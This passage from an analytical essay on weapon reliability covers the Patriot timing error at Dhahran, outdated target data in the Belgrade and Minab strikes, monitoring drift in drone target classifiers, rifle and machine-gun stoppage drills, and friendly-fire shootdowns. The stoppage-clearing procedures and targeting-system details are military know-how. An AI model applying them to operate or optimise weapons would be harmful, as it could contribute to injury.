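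Nowlan and Heap also point out that maintenance can restore the reliability that designers and manufacturers gave a piece of equipment, but can't raise it any further. If a failure threatens safety and no maintenance task makes it unlikely enough, designers have to change the equipment. For example, regular cleaning won't fix a badly shaped extractor, and regular restarts won't fix a classifier that mistakes loaded buses for missile launchers.

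### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Restarts can cure a different kind of fault, in which a program becomes less accurate the longer it runs. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriots, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, was guarding the air base there but did not fire at the Scud. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

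When the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the software calculated a range gate, the region of the sky where the Scud should appear next. It ignored anything outside that region. The software needed the Scud's speed and the time of the last detection to place the range gate correctly.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form (it begins 0.000110011 and goes on forever), much as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the number short and lost about 0.0000000954 seconds for every tenth. There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, which gives

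3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

That is a tiny error for most purposes, but a Scud travels a long way in a third of a second.

| Hours since the last restart | Error in the calculated time | Shift of the range gate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres | Scud off centre but still inside |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres | Patriot starts to lose the Scud |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres | Scud far outside |

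The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2, and to operate in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at about Mach 5. The shift is proportional to both running time and target speed, so the same rounding that would have caused a small error in the expected conditions caused a serious one in Saudi Arabia.

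The Army had two weeks' warning:

- On 11 February the office in charge of the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours.
- On 16 February it released software that compensated for the error.
- On 21 February it told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long.
- On 25 February the battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived.
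- On 26 February the corrected software reached Dhahran.

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A restart every eight hours would have taken the battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes a day and kept the range gate close enough to track a Scud. It was also easy to calculate how often to restart, because the range gate's shift grew in proportion to time and the Patriot lost a Scud when the shift reached 50%. If the shift was 20% after eight hours, it would be 50% after 20 hours.

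Army officials did not do this calculation. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed other crews would not run their systems for so long. Yet this computer was better suited to an age limit than most mechanical parts are, because its failure depended on running time, became likely at a known age, and hardly ever came earlier. A restart would have given the battery a chance to fire at the Scud, though it might still have missed.

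The Israelis had the data because they attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had portable recorders too, but decided not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. That was a reasonable worry during a war, but it left the Americans dependent on Israeli measurements.

### What ages when the code does not

A classifier whose training has stopped gives the same answer to the same image for as long as its computer works properly. Several things around it can still change:

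- The surroundings change with the seasons and the war. Snow falls, buildings burn down, and families fleeing a town pile luggage onto buses.
- The enemy buys new launchers, covers old ones with netting or builds better decoys.
- Cameras get scratched, and technicians may replace one with a newer model that shows colours differently.
- Maps and lists of targets go out of date as people move, build and convert buildings.

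An inspection limit that suits human viewers may be wrong when new classifier software is added to an old sensor. A technician may pass a slightly hazy lens because the picture still looks clear, even though the haze has removed small details that the classifier needs. Engineers have to find the right limit by testing the classifier with worn lenses.

Storage creates another problem. Suppose an army keeps 1,000 drones in a depot for ten years. Technicians can check the motors, batteries and fuzes by flying a sample, much as they would fire a sample of shells. But the drones' target classifier will score as well on its original test images as it did when it arrived, even if the enemy has since replaced every launcher in them. To find out whether the classifier still works, the army has to test it on recent pictures of the enemy's equipment.

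### Strikes based on old target data

On 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs hit the building the crew had aimed at, but the Americans had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav supply agency. In *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, Tenet (1999) told Congress that database shortcomings and procedural errors had kept officials from discovering that they had the wrong location for the headquarters or from finding the embassy's correct location.

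A Pentagon official said in the *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* that a 1997 map showed an unidentified building on the site and still placed the embassy at its old location. The official said that maps are out of date within a week of printing, so planners rely on databases, but the database did not show the embassy's move either. An article on the investigations in FAS's *May 2000 News* (2000) called the failure to update a targeting database the most critical mistake. Someone had already chosen the wrong building, but an up-to-date database might have revealed the error.

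A similar failure seems to have contributed to a much deadlier strike on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing 168 children and 14 adults, according to Iranian state media. Just Security reports that a preliminary American military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that the error came from outdated intelligence. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. A fence separated the school from the base between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target.

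The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least one analyst recorded the changes in 2019, using a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

The database also contained warnings about old information. In July 2026 Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two unnamed sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. This is compatible with the story of the lost note, because a warning that an entry is old can appear even when nobody using the database knows what has changed at the site.

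凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American news coverage, reports that some staff at the command in charge expected the Maven targeting system to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If both accounts are right, some staff relied on a check that Palantir did not consider its job. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article based largely on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Palantir later added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

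The official record is less complete than the one for Belgrade. By late September 2026, the United States had not published its full investigation or publicly accepted responsibility, so much of this account relies on unnamed officials. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike, and that the mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission was more cautious about the cause. A passage quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), written for the campaigning website Antiwar.com, attributes to civil society groups the view that verification failures, including outdated intelligence, were the most likely explanation.

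People chose the targets in both strikes, so neither involved an autonomous weapon. But a drone that relies on a stored map of schools and hospitals has the same weakness, and there may be nobody looking at the target to notice a playground.

Like the dead abort receiver, an outdated entry goes unnoticed until someone needs it. If 3% of the buildings on a target list change their use each year, an entry that nobody has checked for ten years has a 26% chance of being wrong (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The hazard rate is constant, so an old building is no more likely than a new one to change its use next year, but regular checks still help because they find changes that have already happened. If analysts check every entry once a year, about 1.5% of the list will be wrong at any time, compared with about 14% if they check every ten years.

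### A maintenance plan for a learned component

A maintenance plan for a classifier has to say what people will monitor, what result will make them act, and who can stop the weapon being used. For a drone that hunts missile launchers, it might look like this:

| What to monitor | How | What triggers action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Count flights by weather, light and terrain | The mix differs from the test, or a new condition appears | Testers recalculate the error rate, or run new tests |
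| Labels | Count how often the classifier reports a launcher | The rate moves further than chance would explain | Analysts look at the images |
| Errors | People label a random sample of recorded vehicles each week | Too many labels are wrong | Testers retest the classifier |
| Camera | Photograph a test card before each flight | Sharpness or colour is outside its limits | A technician grounds that drone |
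| Enemy equipment | Collect new pictures and captured examples | The enemy adopts a new launcher, cover or decoy | Testers try the classifier on it |
| Maps and target data | Record when someone last checked each entry | An entry passes its age limit | The drone can't attack there until an analyst checks it |

The first two measurements are easy to make because testers don't need to know the right answers. If the drone described earlier, which makes more errors in snow than in desert, flew 30% of its missions in snow instead of 5%, its expected error rate would rise from 1.95% to 6.7%. Testers could calculate this before anyone had checked any labels. A change in the number of reported launchers is harder to interpret, because the enemy may have moved more launchers into the area.

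Checking labels gives the most direct evidence but takes more work. Suppose the classifier normally mislabels 2% of vehicles. If analysts check 100 vehicles a week and raise an alarm when they find six or more errors, they will raise a false alarm about once in 65 weeks. But if the error rate doubles to 4%, they have only a 21% chance of raising the alarm each week, so they will take almost five weeks on average to notice. If they check 500 vehicles a week and raise the alarm at 18 errors, false alarms are about as rare, and the chance of catching the change in the first week rises to about 70%.

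All the drones share one classifier, so analysts can combine their recordings into one large sample, whereas checking one rifle's barrel reveals little about wear in the others. Analysts should also check the error rate in each district separately. If it rises from 2% to 20% in a district with 5% of the flights and stays at 2% elsewhere, the overall rate rises only to 2.9%.

The authority to suspend use should match how many weapons the problem could affect. A technician can ground a drone with a damaged camera, just as an armourer can withdraw a worn rifle. But a classifier error may be in every drone, so someone needs the power to suspend the whole fleet or to forbid attacks in the conditions where the error appears. That person should probably not be the commander who needs the drones that day. The reports about Minab suggest that someone in a hurry can easily dismiss a warning. If a drone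 locks by default when its target data is old, the commander has to obtain a fresh picture before attacking, instead of just closing a message.

The first retesting interval is a guess. For maintenance in general, Nowlan and Heap recommend starting with cautious choices, which can then be revised with experience in service. For the drone, this might mean checking labels every week and retesting at each change of season, then doing so less often only if the error rate stays steady. The schedule should give numbers, unlike the Army's message about the Patriot.

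### How the plan can fail

Drones that destroy themselves when they attack have to transmit their images before impact, and jamming may block the transmission. The missing recordings may then come from the flights in which the enemy was most active, so the remaining recordings could make the classifier look better than it is. Reconnaissance aircraft can fill part of the gap by filming the same districts and bringing the images back for the classifier to label.

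People who check the labels can also make mistakes. If the image shows only a blurred shape, the analyst may make the same mistake as the classifier. If a drone attacks a bus, too little evidence may remain for anyone to discover the error, and if a drone ignores a real launcher, people may have no reason to look at that stretch of road.

An alarm that compares each month with the one before can miss slow changes. If the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, no single month will stand out, but after two years the rate will be 6.8%. Analysts can detect the increase by always comparing new results with those from the test on which officials based their approval.

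Retraining the classifier on recent images may fix some errors but introduce others. Engineers who add thousands of pictures of snow can make it worse at recognising vehicles in the desert, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. If they save effort by letting the old classifier label the new pictures, the retrained classifier may also reproduce the old one's mistakes. It therefore needs testing in the old conditions as well as the new ones.

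An enemy can exploit the alarms by deploying decoys. A few hundred cheap ones made of painted plywood could change the labels enough to suspend a fleet of 200 drones. Raising the alarm threshold would make this harder but would also delay the response to real drift. It may be better to let the drones keep flying during a suspension while an operator approves each target, although this requires enough trained operators and a working radio link.

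## Noticing a failure during use and stopping it

Some failures get past every test and inspection, so the people using the weapon have to deal with them. Soldiers practise drills for this until they can do them under fire without thinking.

### Clearing a rifle stoppage

The Department of the Army teaches two levels of drill for the M16 and M4. One, immediate action, is for a soldier who squeezes the trigger and hears the hammer click but gets no shot. The soldier taps the bottom of the magazine firmly, in case it has slipped, then pulls the charging handle back and releases it to eject whatever is in the chamber and load a new cartridge. The soldier tries to fire again and, if there is another click, changes the magazine and repeats the drill.

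Remedial action is for stoppages that immediate action can't clear. A soldier begins it when immediate action has failed twice, the trigger won't move, or the trigger feels like "mush". The soldier waits until this point to look into the chamber through the port where spent cases come out, then removes the magazine, tries to clear the rifle, and applies the fix for that type of stoppage.

| Stoppage | Cure |
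|---|---|
| Stovepipe (a case stuck sideways) | Pull the case out by hand, work the action and try to fire. If that fails, hold the case and pull the charging handle back. |
| Double feed (one cartridge jammed behind another) | With the magazine out, clear the rifle and check that the chamber is empty. Then load from a fresh magazine. |
| Bolt override (the bolt on top of a cartridge) | With the magazine out, pull the charging handle back as far as it will go and strike it forward. If that fails, pull it back again, hold the bolt back with a tool or finger, and send the handle sharply forward. |

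The Army's rules for these drills include "Treat the symptom" and "Look last". Suppose that immediate action takes 3 seconds and clears 80% of stoppages, while finding the cause and applying the right cure takes 12 seconds. A soldier who starts with the drill needs 3 seconds in most cases and 15 in the rest, an average of 5.4, compared with 12 for one who always looks first. Looking down also takes the soldier's eyes off the enemy, while an unnecessary pull on the charging handle usually wastes only one good cartridge. Soldiers look for the cause later, from behind cover. If the enemy is very close, a soldier with a pistol draws it and deals with the rifle afterwards.

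The drill is slower where acting at the wrong moment could injure the crew. *Performance Problems and Destruction*, a chapter of an Army manual for a heavy machine gun, has the gunner wait five seconds after a misfire because the cartridge could still fire. The gunner then has five more seconds to remove it. If the barrel is hot and the cartridge is still in the chamber after those ten seconds, it has to stay locked there for at least five minutes, in case the heat fires it.

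### A gun that will not stop firing

A machine gun can also fail by continuing to fire after the gunner releases the trigger, which soldiers call a runaway gun. A bent trigger lever, rough edges on the parts that should hold the mechanism back, or a jammed or broken trigger can cause this. The gunner keeps the gun pointed at the target and twists the ammunition belt until the gun jams. The crew leave the cover closed and wait five minutes before clearing the gun and replacing the faulty part.

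The gunner twists the belt to jam the gun, which turns a dangerous failure into a harmless one whichever part is at fault. The gunner has to act quickly, because at 550 rounds a minute a gun empties a 100-round belt in about 11 seconds. If jamming it takes three seconds, the gun will have fired about 28 rounds, all in one direction and towards a target that the gunner chose.

### What the drills depend on

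All these drills require a sign that something is wrong, enough time to act, physical access to the weapon and a fix the user already knows. The user of an autonomous weapon may lack any of these.

Of the things needed to stop a failure, a sign that something is wrong is the hardest to replace. It is obvious when a drone's motor stops. There may be no obvious sign when its classifier confidently mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, because the operator's screen labels the bus as a launcher, the drone dives and the warhead explodes, as in a successful attack. The operator might recognise the bus in the live picture, or somebody on the ground might report it. Otherwise, people may not find out until they examine the wreckage, and they may never find out.

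The faster a weapon operates, the less time there is to notice a failure and stop it. Scharre compares a self-driving car that moves slowly under an attentive driver with one in dense traffic at highway speed. Both cars have a brake and a steering wheel, but in the fast car these controls give a distracted driver only "the illusion of control".

A machine gunner can reach the ammunition belt by hand to stop the gun, but the crew of a drone 40 kilometres away have only a radio link, which the enemy may jam. Some weapons cannot receive commands at all. Scharre warns that it may be impossible to recall Harpy munitions already in the air.

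A user who notices a failure also needs to know how to respond. Scharre gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Its airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot disengaged. Within 11 seconds the pilots realised that they had lost their airspeed readings, and the aircraft was still flying normally at full altitude. The controls worked, but the pilots misread the aircraft's behaviour and made the wrong correction, causing the stall that led to the crash.

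Restarting the computer is the closest equivalent to tapping the magazine of a jammed rifle. A restart would have fixed the clock error that made a Patriot battery miss a Scud in 1991, but a classifier that mislabels a bus will mislabel it again after a restart. For most unexplained targeting errors, the only remedy that works is to stop the weapon from attacking and then look for the cause. Stopping a drone that is searching for launchers means missing some targets, but stopping a battery when its computer reports a missile heading towards it could get the crew killed.

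### How much damage a weapon can do before someone stops it

Scharre calls the harm that a failing system could do before an operator corrects it the system's damage potential. It depends on how destructive each attack is and what is nearby, how quickly the attacks follow one another, how much ammunition the weapon carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to notice the failure and stop it. For the number of wrong attacks, a simple upper limit is

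(time to notice + time to stop) / time between attacks

or the number of shots on board, if that is smaller.

Suppose a system attacks every 10 seconds. Its operator notices the error 60 seconds after the first wrong attack and needs another 10 seconds to stop the system. The system can make seven wrong attacks before the operator stops it, just in time to prevent an eighth.

| Change to the example | Calculation | Wrong attacks |
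|---|---|---|
| None | (60 + 10) / 10 | 7 |
| The operator can stop it instantly | 60 / 10 | 6 |
| The operator notices after 30 seconds | (30 + 10) / 10 | 4 |
| It attacks every 5 seconds | (60 + 10) / 5 | 14 |
| It carries four missiles | Ammunition runs out | 4 |
| Twenty systems fail together | 20 × 7 | 140 |

In this example, noticing the failure sooner prevents three attacks, while a better stop button prevents only one. The last row matters because copies of a weapon share the same software faults. Scharre therefore wants armies to add up the potential damage from all weapons of one type operating at the same time.

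The runaway gun fires far faster than this system, but its gunner hears the failure at once and knows where the bullets are going. The system's seven attacks could hit seven places many kilometres apart.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The batteries were not fully autonomous. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reports that an officer had to give permission before a battery could engage. But software identified the aircraft, so the cases show how people supervise a machine that makes errors without indicating any uncertainty.

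The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. On 22 March a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, but no answer came. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

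The inquiry found several separate weaknesses behind that minute:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to include a descending Tornado.
- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery, and had a poor picture of the aircraft around them.
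- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit did not show. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the crew could not use it because they did not know about the failure.
- The battery could check one type of IFF code but had not loaded another, simpler one that all coalition aircraft used.

Waiting would probably have prevented the deaths, because the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the crew had good reason to think they would be killed if they waited.

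The missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because the Patriot's software counted the lack of a reply when it classified an object as a missile. A crew that saw the missile symbol and then noted that the aircraft had not answered was partly counting the same fact twice.

American investigators put more weight on the transponder, attributing the misidentification to its failure, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They also found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. The British list of causes is more useful for preventing another accident, because the same broad criteria would have endangered any friendly aircraft that descended in the same way without a working IFF.

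Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the official summary, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the others "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain why the operators were fooled. Investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the summary did not give details.

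Three groups agreed, but the two batteries used the same kind of radar and software to look at the same aircraft, so the agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent sightings would have been.

A rule that should have protected friendly aircraft did not help. A Patriot battery commander told FlightGlobal that crews were not allowed to engage an unknown aircraft in a flight corridor, even if its IFF was not working. The rule applies to what the computer has classified as an aircraft, so it offers little protection to an aircraft it has mistaken for a missile.

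### What the Pentagon's advisers recommended

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) considered both shootdowns, along with a third incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. It judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The system was largely automatic, which the task force thought suitable for heavy missile attacks. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile.

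If Patriots had misclassified one friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile, crews would have seen 41 false missile symbols alongside nine real ones, so about four in five symbols would have marked a friendly aircraft. Only two false symbols led to a shootdown, so the real rate was probably lower or other safeguards caught most of the errors. Still, training crews to trust the symbol made much more sense for the war the designers had expected than for this one.

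The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. It also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and a proper repair of the encrypted IFF system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises. The members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The British recommended checking each aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail.

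### The USS Gettysburg

Some of the same weaknesses contributed to a more recent shootdown, on which the US Navy published its findings in December 2025. On 22 December 2024, after a Houthi attack with drones and missiles, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two aviators ejected before the ship's missile hit. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

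The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently, but the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The Navy later found that the software problem affecting IFF was not confined to cruisers, and has spent more than $55 million fixing this and other faults in the ships' combat system.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives a timeline of a friendly-fire incident in which the main problem was the delay between the warning and the order to stop. While the missiles were in flight, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," and others in the carrier group also began to suspect friendly fire. Yet the officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired only twice, and a third jet it had targeted escaped. A weapon that attacked every 10 seconds could have made about 30 attacks in those five minutes.

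Breaking Defense (2025) reports that, despite the faulty equipment, investigators blamed sailors throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on information from the ship's technology. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group, and the failure of sailors on the cruiser to challenge the decision forcefully enough. The cruiser had operated with the group for only seven of the previous 45 days.

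### Keeping a person in charge

A human can supervise a weapon in two ways. The weapon can propose a target and wait for approval, in which case it is not strictly autonomous, or it can attack unless someone stops it. The difference matters most when the radio fails. If jamming blocks one command in five, an operator who has to stop wrong attacks will fail to stop one in five of those they notice. An operator who has to approve attacks will lose one in five of the good ones, but the jamming won't cause any wrong attacks.

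Scharre thinks the main benefit of having a person involved is that they can stop a weapon from repeating a mistake, though he does not expect them to prevent every failure. The 2003 shootdowns give this view only limited support. People knew about the Tornado shootdown well before the second one, but the eleven days between them were too few to retrain the crews or change the software.

We can't estimate from these cases how often supervision works, because in all of them people approved a wrong target. Nobody has published a count of the times when a crew saw a false missile symbol and rightly held fire. The cases do show that approval adds little when the person's only evidence is the machine's own label. An operator with a live picture of the bus can judge the target much better than a Patriot crew looking at a symbol.

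Operators also need time for each decision. If checking a target properly takes 15 seconds and each drone finds one every two minutes, eight drones will take up all of an operator's time. With 20 drones, the operator will have to approve most targets without checking them properly, or let most of them go.

### Alarms

An alarm can alert operators to a confident error, which otherwise gives no sign that something is wrong. Alarms that report when a known piece of equipment has stopped working are easy to build if engineers have listed the ways it can fail. Such an alarm would have told the Tornado's crew and the sailors on the Gettysburg that their IFF systems had failed.

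An alarm for unfamiliar objects is much harder to build. One method sounds the alarm when the classifier's confidence is low, but a classifier can be confident and wrong, as the US Air Force's missile-recognition program was. Other methods compare each new image with the training data, but they too can fail to flag an unfamiliar object, such as a bus with a loaded roof.

Even a good alarm can go off too often. Suppose that a drone sees 1,000 vehicles in a day, ten of them unfamiliar. Its alarm for unfamiliar vehicles catches nine of the ten but also goes off for 5% of the familiar ones. The operator gets about 59 alarms, of which about 50 are false, and is likely to start dismissing them. A less sensitive alarm would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the unfamiliar vehicles. The 90% catch rate would hold only for the kinds of unfamiliar vehicle that testers had tried.

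Many alarms at once can hide the one that matters. Scharre describes how the operators at Three Mile Island, whose control room had some 2,000 alarms, took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a pressure valve was stuck open. The valve's indicator light had also failed. A drone that holds its fire when the alarm sounds doesn't rely on an overloaded operator, but an enemy could then protect a launcher by making it look strange enough to set off the alarm.

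### Limits on time, area and number of attacks

Limiting how long and how widely a weapon can search reduces the chance of a failure, even one that nobody would notice. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Suppose both have the same fault, and an object that could trigger it comes into view once every ten hours of searching, on average. The chance of encountering such an object during a flight would be under 1% for the HARM and about 22% for the Harpy. The real difference would probably be larger, because the HARM also searches a much smaller area.

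Both weapons destroy themselves when they attack, so each can hit only one wrong target. A drone that carries several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out. Scharre thinks such a drone might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours. Designers could make it lock its weapons after two attacks until an operator had looked at the results. In the earlier example, this would cut the seven wrong attacks to two. It would also stop the drone after two correct attacks, which could be a serious handicap if the radio link was down.

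A time limit is little use for air defence, which has to be ready day and night. An area limit could help, but only if the weapon applies it before classifying the target. The Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base. If the Patriot's software had blocked all shots into a return corridor, an aircraft there would have been safe even when the software classified it as a missile. The drawback is that a real missile flying down the corridor would also get through, and an enemy who learned the corridor's location could send missiles along it.

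Even one wrong attack within the limits may be unacceptable. Scharre points out that a fully autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis could attack a lawful enemy target before anyone had decided to go to war.

### Self-destruction

A self-destruct device can destroy a weapon that has found no target or no longer responds to commands. If a timer sets it off, it needs no radio link, but it won't prevent an attack that happens before the timer runs out.

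A self-destruct device can also fail. In the Norwegian trials, the M85 bomblet's backup fuze failed nine of the 35 times it was needed. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 43%. A drone's device would be different and perhaps much better, but its failure rate still needs to be measured. If an army launched 1,000 drones, 50 found no target, and self-destruction failed as often as the M85's backup did, about 13 armed drones would come down intact, where children or enemy engineers might find them.

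A drone's self-destruct device can endanger people below even when it works perfectly. The danger is small over the sea, but over a town the drone should first fly to a safe place, if its navigation still works. The explosion may also destroy recordings that investigators need.

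## Finding the cause and correcting weapons already in service

A soldier who clears a jam has dealt with one rifle for the moment. If thousands of rifles jam for the same reason, someone has to find that reason and change the rifle, its ammunition or the way soldiers look after it. Engineers organise this work as a loop, which they call a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system:

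1. Users report each failure in enough detail for someone else to study it.
2. Analysts look for a cause that explains the reports, then try to make the weapon fail in the same way on purpose.
3. Engineers change the design, the ammunition, the manual or the training.
4. Testers repeat the conditions that caused the failure, and check that the weapon still does everything else it did before.

New reports from the field then show whether the correction worked.

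Failure reports can mislead analysts who don't know how often the weapon worked. Suppose soldiers fire 300,000 rounds from cartridge lot A and report 60 jams, then fire 50,000 rounds from lot B and report 40. Lot B jams four times as often, once in 1,250 rounds compared with once in 5,000, but an analyst who sees only the number of jams would think lot A was worse. By the arithmetic used for acceptance tests, testers who think they have fixed lot B need to fire about 3,750 rounds without a jam before they have good evidence that the rate has fallen at all.

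### The M16 in Vietnam

American troops in Vietnam had trouble with the M16 soon after they received it in the mid-1960s. Spent cases often stuck in the chamber, and soldiers had to push them out with a cleaning rod, which not all of them had. According to RallyPoint's *M-16 a bureaucratic horror story*, soldiers complained in letters to their parents, and enough parents forwarded the letters to their congressmen to prompt an inquiry. The Army's M16 Rifle Review Panel records that the House Armed Services Committee appointed a special subcommittee under Congressman Richard Ichord in May 1967. The subcommittee published its *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* that October.

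The subcommittee mainly blamed the propellant. The rifle's designers had developed it with a powder called IMR, but the Army later switched to ball propellant, which made the rifle cycle faster and left more dirt in it. Hadzima, who reproduces part of the hearings on a private website, says the Army preferred ball propellant because it was cheaper and could be made from a huge surplus of old artillery powder. Early trials with IMR powder were therefore not a reliable guide to how the rifle would perform with ball propellant.

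The chamber made the problem worse. It was bare steel, which rusted in the humid climate, and a case that expands against a pitted surface is hard to pull out. Many soldiers also couldn't clean their rifles properly. According to WeaponsMan, a blog about military weapons, inspectors found carbon in the chamber and bolt, too much oil, grit in the magazines, and worn extractors that nobody had replaced. Cleaning equipment, spare parts and manuals were scarce, and many officers and sergeants knew little about the rifle.

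Hadzima complains that the Army told soldiers the malfunctions were their own fault, and Bartocci, writing in a trade magazine, accuses the Army's Ordnance Corps of negligence. The inspections suggest that the Army was partly right about dirty rifles. But an investigation should not end at "soldiers did not clean their rifles" if nobody gave them the means to do it.

The Army fitted a new buffer to slow the bolt, lined the chamber with chrome to resist rust, and supplied more cleaning kits and better instructions. Hadzima says that malfunctions continued after the new buffer arrived. Going back to IMR powder would not have been a simple fix, since rifles with the new buffer were less reliable with it than with ball propellant in Army trials. This was probably because engineers had by then adjusted the rifle to suit ball propellant.

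USATECOM's *Final Report on Product Improvement Test of Submachine Gun* shows that a set of corrections can have mixed results. The Army's test command compared a short-barrelled relative of the M16 with the version before it. Chromed chambers reduced failures to extract, but the new plastic latches on the charging handle broke at −65°F (−54°C), making them worse than the latches they replaced. Several new coatings and surface treatments showed no advantage against corrosion. If the Army had counted only total stoppages, the improvement from the chrome could have hidden the weakness in the latches.

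### How one torpedo fault hid the next

A torpedo fails out of sight, so the cause is harder to find than in a jammed rifle, which an armourer can inspect. In the Second World War, the crew that fired a torpedo often knew only that they had heard no explosion, or had heard one too early. The American navy's Mark 14 torpedo had several serious faults, and *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) describes how they concealed one another.

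The Mark 14 torpedo was supposed to pass under a ship and explode when its Mark 6 exploder sensed the ship's magnetic field. The exploder also had a contact mechanism that should have worked if the torpedo struck the hull. Torpedoes were expensive, so before the war the navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target. It used practice torpedoes with a camera in place of the magnetic sensor, and called the tests a success because the torpedoes passed under the target ships. The live torpedoes ran about three metres too deep, which these tests were badly suited to reveal.

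On 24 December 1941, the submarine Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and missed with all of them. Other captains had similar results, but the Bureau of Ordnance, the navy's weapons office, blamed the captains. After taking over a submarine command in June 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood determined how deep the torpedoes ran by having submarines fire them through nets. By then the Pacific Fleet's submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production.

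Once crews set their torpedoes to run shallower, early explosions and duds increased sharply. It must have looked as though the correction had made the torpedo worse. An invented example shows why it had not. Suppose that 60% of torpedoes run too deep, half of the rest explode too early, and 60% of those that reach the hull are duds. Out of 100 torpedoes:

| Correction | Too deep | Explode early | Duds | Work |
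|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Depth | 0 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Depth, with the magnetic sensor switched off | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| All three faults | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

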